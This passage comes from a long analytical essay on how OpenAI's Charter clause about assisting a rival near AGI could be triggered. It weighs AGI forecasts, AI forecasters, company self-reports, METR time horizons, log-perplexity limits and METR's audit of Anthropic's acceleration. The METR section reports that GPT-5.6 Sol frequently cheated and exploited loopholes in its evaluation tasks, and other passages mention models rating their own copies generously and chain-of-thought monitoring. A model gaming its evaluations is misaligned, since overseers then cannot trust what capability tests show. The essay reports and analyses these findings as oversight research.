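
independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, which is modest, 43 questions are worth about eight. A thousand questions would still be worth fewer than ten, because the formula can't exceed 1/ρ. It would take six rounds of 43 questions, or 12 years, to get the equivalent of 43 independent results, assuming the rounds are independent of each other. By then OpenAI's question would probably have answered itself.

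Large surveys can hide this problem. In the 2025 survey, some participants gave ranges that they were 80 percent sure would contain the result. Epoch AI's figures imply that about 77 percent of 906 ranges did, which looks like excellent calibration, but the ranges covered only seven results. They contained the SWE-bench score 87 percent of the time and the revenue figure only 58 percent of the time. In another year, one or two more surprises like revenue could make the same people look badly overconfident.

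Questions with three-month deadlines would give forecasters a track record sooner, but there is little evidence that skill at predicting next quarter's model releases carries over to forecasting AGI.

### The latest dates

Public forecasts of AGI differ by more than 20 years, partly because they refer to different events. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues) reports on a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has two main AGI questions, each with a list of required tests, and only the harder one includes a robotics task. The AI Futures Project published its latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November 2026. It predicts a "superhuman AI researcher", which roughly means AI good enough that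 a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

| Source | Date of forecast | What has to happen | Median date | Even odds within two years of December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if before 2100 | No |
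| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 | No |
| AI Impacts' survey (Sandkühler and colleagues) | October 2023 | Unaided machines outperform humans in every possible task | 2047 | No |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | July 2026 | One system passes a set of tests | 23 August 2028 | Yes, if the date still stands |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including robotics | October 2032 | No |
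| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | Yes, without a deliberate slowdown |

The Charter describes a different event from any of these. Machines could outperform people at most economically valuable work without beating them at every task, so AI Impacts' date may be too late for OpenAI's purpose. The AI Futures Project's date may be too early, because an AI that is superhuman at AI research might still be useless at nursing or plumbing. Passing the Metaculus tests wouldn't show that a system could do most jobs.

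The panel's dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80 percent likely. On that assumption, the median expert gives a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2039. Multiplying the two gives an overall chance of about 20 percent by 2039, and the chance within two years must be lower. The result is only approximate because both figures are medians.

The panel's question asks how panellists will vote, and *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises the habit of reading the answers as the probability of the event itself. If a system met the definition a year before half the panel accepted that it did, a trigger tied to the vote would go off a year late. The post acknowledges that asking people about others' opinions can make them more honest, which is also the idea behind Bayesian truth serum.

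AI Impacts' result is three years old. Each researcher gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and analysts then had to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Both steps involve judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* The survey's median is also unstable, since it was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

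The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts more often. *AI 2027* originally presented 2027 as the most likely year for AI to automate coding. By the end of December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had moved his date to "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The update followed new results from METR, and Kokotajlo was also impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change. Kokotajlo then gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. Three months later, he and all his co-authors expected one in 2027.

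The reason for the November revision was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Evidence about one company therefore moved a forecast for the whole field by more than a year. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but they thought these were very unlikely to change the conclusion.

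Other people revised their forecasts after the same report. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, welcomed the direction of the changes but complained that many people were only correcting for having failed to take the companies' own statements seriously. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, "but not so far under", and said he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. His forecast therefore reaches even odds over a two-year window but not over a one-year window. Because these forecasters were responding to the same report, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it from separate sources.

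OpenAI has little reason to consider one AGI forecast more reliable than another. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five kinds of forecaster, found that all of them had shortened their estimates in recent years, and judged none especially reliable.

### A trigger set off by the calendar

On 26 July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus for weakly general AI was 23 August 2028, from about 1,800 forecasters. That was two years and four weeks away, so the chance of success within two years was slightly below one half. If nobody changed their forecast, that chance would reach 50 percent on 23 August 2026 and exceed it the next day. If OpenAI had tied its promise to this number, it would have to stop competing on that day, even though nobody had learned anything new about AI.

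Four weeks without success could count as evidence, but how much they matter depends on the forecaster's reasoning. With a constant hazard rate, the median is always the same distance ahead, so the forecast date should move one day later every day. The chance of success within two years would stay at about 49 percent and never set off the trigger. But a forecaster who thought success impossible before 2027 would have no reason to change the date after an August without success.

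You can't tell from a published median which kind of forecaster produced it, and it may include forecasts that people haven't updated. An agreement could avoid stopping a company because of these flaws in the median by requiring forecasters to enter their full curve of probabilities over time on the day of the decision.

### From the whole field to one company

All of these forecasts are about whether anyone will succeed, so each company's chance can be no higher than the forecast probability. Someone who trusts the panel's experts can therefore conclude that no company is close to meeting the Charter's example.

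A high forecast for the field does not by itself show that any one project is likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that somebody builds AGI within two years, and that companies succeed independently at constant rates. The field's total hazard over the two years is then ln 2, or about 0.693. If the leading project accounts for a share *s* of that hazard, its own chance of success is 1 − exp(−0.693*s*).

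| Leading project's share of the field's total hazard | Its chance of success when the field's is 50% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7% |
| 50% | 29% |
| 80% | 43% |

Nobody can read a company's share from a public forecast, because it depends on evidence that the companies keep private.

OpenAI could still use the field's forecast to decide when to start assessing individual companies more closely. Detailed assessments are expensive and intrusive, and there is little point in them while the field's chance of success, which is the upper limit on any one company's chance, is very low. Since forecasters have mostly expected AI results later than they came, OpenAI should probably begin well before the field's chance reaches 50 percent. The 2022 experts gave an average chance of about 25 percent to AI results that then happened, which suggests 25 percent as a rough starting point.

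### AI systems as forecasters

An AI system might seem a good choice for the neutral estimator because it owns no shares and isn't looking for a job. It is also quick. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that a team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars.

AI systems have become much better forecasters since mid-2025. Metaculus runs a regular contest between ten professional forecasters and a team made up of the ten best AI systems. The score is the AI team's average lead per question, so a negative score means the professionals won. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports scores of −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The summer 2026 difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). This doesn't prove that the two teams are equally good, but any difference is small compared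 with how much the scores vary from question to question.

The choice of AI system matters a great deal. A team of all 274 systems scored −12.08, while four of the ten professionals individually ranked above every AI system. If an agreement called for "an AI forecast" without naming the system, the parties could easily disagree about which one to use.

AI systems did even better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. Two of them took the top places in early September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. In August, de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) had reported that AI systems were probably level with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) had responded to an earlier round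 of such claims, objecting that the full research was less favourable to AI than the summaries. Both sources have a commercial interest, since de Neufville works with Preseen, which sells AI forecasts, and Good Judgment sells the work of superforecasters.

These contests mostly use ordinary questions about whether something will happen, but applying the Charter clause requires a conditional forecast, such as the rival's chance of success if OpenAI keeps competing. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts interviewed expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

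AI forecasting systems aren't necessarily neutral either, even though they have no money of their own at stake. Astral Codex Ten estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, but their developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, could train them to give convenient answers about the race. An independent forecasting firm would be a safer choice, provided that its system didn't run on a model made by one of the competing developers. Its customers might still have a stake, because hedge funds are among the first buyers of such forecasts and an estimate that could make OpenAI stop competing would move markets.

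Running many copies of an AI system adds little if they make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.8, the formula for correlated questions implies that their average is never worth more than 1/0.8, or 1.25, independent forecasters. AI systems' forecasts also can't be scored until the results are known. A system that performed well in summer 2026 won't have a record on two-year questions until 2028, when a newer system will probably have replaced it.

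One advantage of a fixed system over a human panel is that two companies could agree on a version, give it the same file of evidence and both check the resulting estimate. They could also remove one document at a time to see which ones the estimate depends on. But unless the agreement fixed the contents of the file in advance, the leading project could privately test hundreds of versions of the file and submit the one that produced the estimate it wanted.

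## What companies predict and report about their own progress

A forecaster, human or machine, must judge the leading project largely on evidence from the project itself. Some of that evidence is already public. Company leaders make predictions with specific dates, and their staff publish measurements of how fast the work is progressing.

### Predictions with deadlines

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its own software in May 2026. Anthropic uses AI far more than most companies, yet it was apparently still short of 90 percent eight months after Amodei's first deadline. His prediction was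 too early, but it was much closer than a prediction of no change would have been, since Claude's share was in the low single digits before February 2025.

The share of code written by AI is also a poor guide to how much faster a company is working. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time writing code, and AI now does 80 percent of that writing instantly. A job that took 100 hours now takes 60, so the engineers finish it 1.67 times as fast, even though the coding part goes five times as fast.

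Also in March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems that, among other things, match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work alone for days or weeks. The forecast period hasn't ended. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that, if the trend held, AI could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks. That would be at the late end of its forecast or after it. It may never be clear whether the condition about Nobel Prize winners has been met, because Anthropic didn't name a test or a judge.

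OpenAI appears to have the better record. In October 2025 Altman announced two internal goals, an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had met the first goal. It defines the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had still needed a person to intervene. That is compatible with OpenAI's definition, but someone with a stricter definition could conclude from the same data that OpenAI had missed the goal.

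OpenAI has described its 2028 goal differently at different times. In June 2026 it said that by March 2028 it "may have a significant fraction of our research being done by AI systems" alongside its own researchers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. In September it was again aiming for an automated researcher by that date. If AI does 40 percent of OpenAI's research in March 2028, the company could say it had met June's expectation, while a critic could say it had missed September's target.

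These are too few predictions to measure anyone's calibration. A goal is also weaker evidence of forecasting skill than a prediction about something outside the company's control, because OpenAI could move staff and computers to the intern project as September approached.

Economists have better data on insiders from ordinary businesses. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and an anonymous materials conglomerate, where employees traded on questions about their own company's business. The market forecasts had a mean squared error up to 25 percent lower than those of the companies' experts, which corresponds to a typical error about 13 percent smaller. But Google's employees were too optimistic about Google. An earlier paper by Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that new employees tended to be optimistic and that the bias was stronger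 on days when Google's share price was rising.

This suggests basing a trigger on estimates from many of a project's engineers instead of its chief executive, and lowering those estimates somewhat, though it's unclear by how much. The bias at Google shrank over time as experienced traders bet against it. They had gained that experience from questions that were settled quickly, and an engineer betting on AGI within two years doesn't get that practice.

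### Counting the work that AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude runs the work and people supervise. The share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to rate how far Claude had automated the work. A model might rate work done by another copy of itself too generously. An outside body could test for this by having people re-rate a random sample.

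Even if the ratings are perfect, it isn't obvious how to extrapolate from two numbers. If the share gains another 25 points in the next six months, it will be 51 percent in February 2027. If the odds instead grow again by the factor that took them from about 1:99 to 26:74, the share will be 92 percent. Neither figure is a probability of AGI, since the index covers only one kind of work at one company.

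Developers also survey their staff and report the answers in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting tools, and none thought it could. The model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests, so the company relied mainly on this survey to conclude that Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for automating research.

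Sixteen people is a small sample. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random, a result of none out of 16 would be compatible with up to 17 percent of the staff thinking that the model could do the job. The same employees' estimates of how much the model had raised their productivity ranged from 30 to 700 percent. People can also be wrong about the direction of the effect. In an experiment that METR ran with experienced programmers in early 2025, they believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown itself is out of date, but it is a good reason not to let a survey decide whether a trigger has gone off. (METR later collected staff polls at Anthropic itself.)

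### One model, three time horizons

METR's time horizon is less subjective. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the procedure, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a whole day, and records how often it succeeds at each. METR then fits a curve of roughly this form:

chance of success on a task = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)ᵇ),

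where *t* is the time a skilled person needs, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *H* is the time horizon. When *t* = *H* the chance is one half. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against a common misreading: a horizon of ten hours doesn't mean that the model can run for ten hours.

The estimates are rough even when testing goes smoothly. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

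With GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June 2026, something did go wrong. OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a version without its usual safety restrictions, and access to its raw reasoning. METR (2026) found that the model tried to cheat more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. METR normally counts an attempt that breaks the rules or exploits a loophole as a failure. R&D World gives the results of that rule and two others:

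| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours (range 13 to 11,400) |
| As success | More than 270 hours |

Each rule has some justification. A model that cheats hasn't done the task, but it might have done it honestly if cheating had been impossible, so counting every such attempt as a failure could make the model look weaker than it is. Leaving the attempts out avoids judging them, but it removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most when measuring a capable model. METR said it didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

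Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that time horizons were doubling roughly every four months. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours comes entirely from a scoring decision, but at that pace it equals about a year and a half of progress, which is most of the Charter's two-year window.

METR is independent of OpenAI, but it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post because METR had seen sensitive information. They approved the post even though it was unflattering. Outsiders can't tell whether they would have approved one with worse results.

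### OpenAI publishes its log-perplexity

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI released a measurement that developers usually keep secret. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company mainly gauges progress by how well a model predicts text before further training shapes it into a product. Developers first train a model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous body of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. Developers then use other methods, such as rewarding good answers, to bring out particular abilities.

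Suppose the base model reads a text of *N* tokens and gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on. Then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *pN*) / *N*.

A perfect predictor would score 0, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score ln 2, or about 0.69. OpenAI calculates this score on a sample of its internal code that it keeps out of the training data. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the sample as a fixed snapshot, so the company can compare models from different years on the same text.

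| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that OpenAI connects with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| An unnamed later model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown, but "transformative" |

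The third column is the geometric mean, exp(−log-perplexity), assuming natural logarithms. Even small differences may be important, because a model that predicts code slightly better on average may have learned something difficult that matters only occasionally.

The range in the last row is Pachocki's prediction. He extrapolates from recent progress and expects new abilities in that range, though he doesn't know what they will be and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also thinks AI could make many rapid discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, similar to what he had seen in mathematics. He thinks work on controlling AI probably won't keep up. OpenAI's scores had already improved steeply in 2026, which he attributes mostly to long-term research and computing power and to a lesser extent to automation.

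He therefore proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and agree on what they would have to achieve before exceeding it. One possible condition is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. He gave no figure for the limit and no date, according to PYMNTS.

On 30 November Altman and Brockman followed with an essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which they argued for limits on how capable AI can be relative to people. The limits could rise over time, and OpenAI wants developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the essay describes perplexity as OpenAI's closest approximation of a model's IQ and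 makes the ability to monitor models the main test for passing the first threshold. The essay doesn't give a number either. Altman called the plan "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

Unlike the Charter clause, a common limit would stop every developer at the same point, so nobody would have to decide which company was ahead or whether it was value-aligned, and no company would have to lend engineers to a competitor. But a company that was far behind could keep going until it caught up, and the leader would lose its advantage while it waited. OpenAI took some of this risk when it paused training of its most capable models in September, which it says it did without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

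### Comparing scores between companies

Microsoft was the first to respond with its own score. According to thezvi, Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, announced that the base model MAI-2 had scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test text. He said this was in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the figures were directly comparable because Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use its text and both companies split text into tokens the same way.

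Suleyman added that this was a special case. Suppose a file contains 1,000 bytes. One company's software splits it into 300 tokens, which its model predicts with a log-perplexity of 0.80. Another company's software splits it into 250 longer tokens, and its model's log-perplexity is 0.96. The second model looks worse, but the total error is 240 in both cases. Dividing by the number of bytes instead of tokens removes the difference, and Suleyman suggested reporting scores that way. thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change in how text is split into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

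Companies would also need a shared test text. If a developer trained on the text, its model's score would improve without the model getting smarter, so somebody would have to keep the text secret from every developer being tested. OpenAI's internal code can't be the shared text because OpenAI already has access to it.

Anthropic had published no comparable figure by early December. thezvi urged it to publish one, but pointed out that it had recently sold shares to the public and that securities law restricted what it could say during a "quiet period" lasting until 14 December. He quotes a warning in its prospectus that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". A trigger that depended on voluntary disclosure could therefore fail for legal reasons even if the company was willing to disclose.

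### What a limit on log-perplexity would miss

OpenAI lists four weaknesses of the measure. Scores are hard to compare across companies, perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about, and it leaves out improvements made after pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest possible score either, because some of the text is inherently unpredictable. As models approach that minimum, Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to accompany larger increases in intelligence, so the trend line could flatten and look reassuring when the danger is greatest.

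Omitting later training weakens a limit the most. As thezvi observes, OpenAI's chart shows little difference between the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Between those releases, OpenAI taught its models to reason at length before answering, and they became far better at mathematics and programming. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

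In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress such a limit would allow. He took 19 downloadable reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the log-perplexity of the base model behind each one. He fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its log-perplexity and release date. Among models with equal log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52 percent of the progress would have continued under a fixed limit, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent.

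If that holds for the leading companies, a limit on log-perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it holds, because companies that couldn't improve their base models would put more money and talent into everything else, which might make the remaining progress faster than it was in his data. Halving the speed could still greatly help people who need time to build better monitoring, though progress would continue.

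Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, has raised a different problem. OpenAI tests its models on code, and developers have been training recent models on more code, so part of the steep improvement in 2026 may only reflect the change in training data. Ivanov got much the same result whether he used code, web pages or miscellaneous text, which weakens the objection, although his models weren't OpenAI's.

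It is also unclear whether better prediction caused the new abilities. Log-perplexity and mathematical skill both improved over time, as did almost everything in AI, and thezvi doubts that jumps in both prove a causal link. According to PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low perplexity score doesn't prove accuracy. A model can be excellent at predicting what people write, including their mistakes.

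Log-perplexity has one clear advantage over the time horizon. GPT-5.6 Sol could exploit loopholes in METR's tasks, but a base model has no task to cheat at, since its score is an average of the probabilities it gave. The developer can still cheat, though it is easier to fake a bad score than a good one. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing that letter, so its log-perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, even though it could be highly capable in every other way. A company trying to stay within a limit might find a subtler trick. A leading project that wanted OpenAI's help would need to fake a good score, and a secret test text would make that hard.

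### From a measurement to a probability

The Charter's example requires a probability of AGI, and no measurement gives one until somebody decides what level counts as AGI. Suppose a rival's base model scores 0.76 today, and an estimator expects the score to fall by 0.07 over the next two years, with a standard deviation of 0.02. All of these figures except the 0.76 are invented.

If AGI arrives when the score reaches 0.70, the rival needs a fall of 0.06, which is half a standard deviation less than the expected fall. Under a normal distribution, the rival has a 69 percent chance of achieving this. If AGI arrives at 0.68, the rival needs a fall of 0.08 and has a 31 percent chance.

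| Level that amounts to AGI | Fall needed | Chance within two years | Does OpenAI have to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.06 | 69% | Yes |
| 0.68 | 0.08 | 31% | No |

Both levels come from the range where Pachocki expects new abilities, though he doesn't claim that either is AGI. Plausible errors in the other inputs matter less. The verdicts don't change if the rival's true score is 0.755 or 0.765, or if the standard deviation is 0.04 instead of 0.02, which makes the two chances 60 and 40 percent. A different expected rate of progress could change the verdicts, but there is a record from which to estimate that rate.

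Companies have no such record of predicting which score would correspond to AGI. Pachocki writes that it wasn't at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which scores. AGI may not correspond to any score, because a base model could be very good at predicting code while the finished system still couldn't run a shop or look after a patient.

An honest estimator would assign probabilities to several levels. Suppose one gives a 40 percent probability that 0.70 is enough, 20 percent that 0.68 is needed, and 40 percent that AGI requires something that can't be achieved within two years. With a 69 percent chance of reaching 0.70 and a 31 percent chance of reaching 0.68, the chance of success is 0.4 × 69 + 0.2 × 31, or about 34 percent. A colleague who agrees about everything else but assigns 70, 20 and 10 percent to the same three possibilities gets about 55 percent. The two could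 study the same confidential training results and still disagree about whether OpenAI had to stop.

### Whether the probability should decide

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) faced a similar choice, between risk thresholds and capability thresholds, in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A risk threshold limits how likely a given harm may be. For example, it might say that a model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. A capability threshold, such as OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, states what a model must not be able to do without further safeguards. They consider risk thresholds more principled, because risk is what people want to limit, but much harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and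 then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. Risk thresholds could play a more direct role if risk estimates become more reliable.

Their argument is about the chance of harm, but the part about reliability also applies to the chance of success, perhaps more strongly. Someone estimating the risk of a cyberattack can study past attacks and test the model that might help with the next one, but nobody has built AGI, so there are no past cases to study and no system to test. Companies that would gain or lose from the estimate can also dispute it indefinitely, while a measured score is harder to dispute.

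The part about principle applies less well here. The probability of harm is close to what people care about, but the chance that a rival builds AGI within two years is only a proxy for the danger of a race. That danger depends on how close the competitors are to each other. OpenAI would therefore lose less by replacing its probability with a measurement than a regulator would by giving up the probability of harm. Comparing two companies' scores might even serve the clause's purpose better.

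A company that isn't sure how dangerous a model is can set its capability threshold low and accept some unnecessary delay. Setting a low threshold for a rival's progress wouldn't protect OpenAI in the same way, because a false alarm would commit it to helping a company that was far from building AGI.

Under the recommendation, the parties to the Charter clause would keep the probability as the purpose of the rule and write a measured level into the agreement. With an expected fall of 0.07, a rival has exactly even odds at a score of 0.77 if AGI arrives at 0.70, or 0.75 if AGI arrives at 0.68. The parties would still have to argue about what counts as AGI, but they could do so when drafting the agreement, before they knew which of them would be ahead. They would also have to revisit the number. If progress sped up so that the expected fall was 0.10, the right level would be 0.80 or 0.78, and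 a rival could pass even odds well before reaching the score in the contract.

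## What outsiders found when companies opened their records

A threshold in an agreement is useful only if someone outside the leading project can check the measurement. Auditors face a similar problem because some figures in company accounts are managers' estimates, such as how much of what customers owe will never be paid. They can test an estimate by examining the managers' method and data, making their own estimate to compare, or checking later events. METR examined Anthropic's method in the spring of 2026 and made an independent estimate in the autumn. Later events have so far provided little evidence for the third kind of test.

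### Examining the method

In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report with a section on the danger of AI automating AI research. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey about how employees used Anthropic's models. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk. METR objected to the sample size and to the wording and coarseness of the questions. Its own earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

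METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work itself. Suppose a model can't replace any researcher but lets each one test five ideas a day instead of one. Employees would truthfully say that it couldn't do their jobs, but the company's progress might still double.

A reviewer can show in this way that an argument is weak, but not that its conclusion is false. METR also had only part of the evidence. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished material, including internal tests of AI's research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this material through other work with the company, but it needed much more to produce its own number.

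### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR got most of what it needed in a deep-access assessment, an investigation in which an outside body sees a developer's unpublished data and may interview its staff. It published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the project ran from 12 August to 29 October and occupied the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, which is roughly half a year's work for one person. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

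*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes METR's summary of what it saw at Anthropic. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. The data included test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models, the computing power it used, staff numbers, lines of code, spending on AI agents, internal surveys and forecasts of a future model's results. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant data.

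Two Anthropic researchers, whom METR believed to be the company's best-informed people on measuring acceleration, spent a lot of time collecting and analyzing data. Their help probably made it possible to finish the project in 11 weeks, but it also left METR dependent on employees of the company it was assessing. A financial auditor can ask a company's bank to confirm a balance, but probably nobody outside Anthropic has an independent record of its unpublished test scores.

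### How much faster Anthropic was moving

The main measurement METR could publish uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's models improved on the index 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR also considered evidence it couldn't publish. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times that rate.

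METR estimated a higher speed-up than the 1.7 Anthropic had reported in its system card for Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's explanation is that it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, whose training finished between July and October. The unreleased models' scores rule out the possibility that Anthropic made one big jump, with its Mythos model, and otherwise kept to its old pace. Mowshowitz points out that people who saw only the public models could argue this.

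The data don't rule out a jump combined with a smaller acceleration. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports this objection from Toby Ord, who also questioned OpenAI's log-perplexity chart. Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off gain. After allowing for that gain, Ord finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart several ways and finds that a jump with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits quite well.

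METR repeated its own analysis with different statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models. Almost every version showed progress about twice as fast, according to Rodriguez, although Bot Mutiny gives a full range of 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from every developer, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

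| How the analyst reads the scores | Later rate as a multiple of the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR, main estimate | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card, without the newest models | 1.7 |
| dprkay, a jump with Mythos and a steeper slope | 1.63 |
| Ord, allowing for a one-off gain from a bigger training run | 1.4 |
| METR, with every developer's models | 1.4 |

All of these show an acceleration, but only some show a doubling. The index could overstate or understate the acceleration. It covers tasks that are easy to grade, and messier work may not have sped up as much. METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make a normal year afterwards look fast. On the other hand, Rodriguez notes that AI's scores in mathematics hadn't accelerated much even as it began to solve famous open problems.

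### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the current acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80 percent. If Anthropic's pace of progress doubled, that would mean it would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helped people with their research and made few contributions entirely on its own, though there were signs that this would soon change. This was the possibility METR thought Anthropic had overlooked in February, that AI could speed up a laboratory without being able to do research alone.

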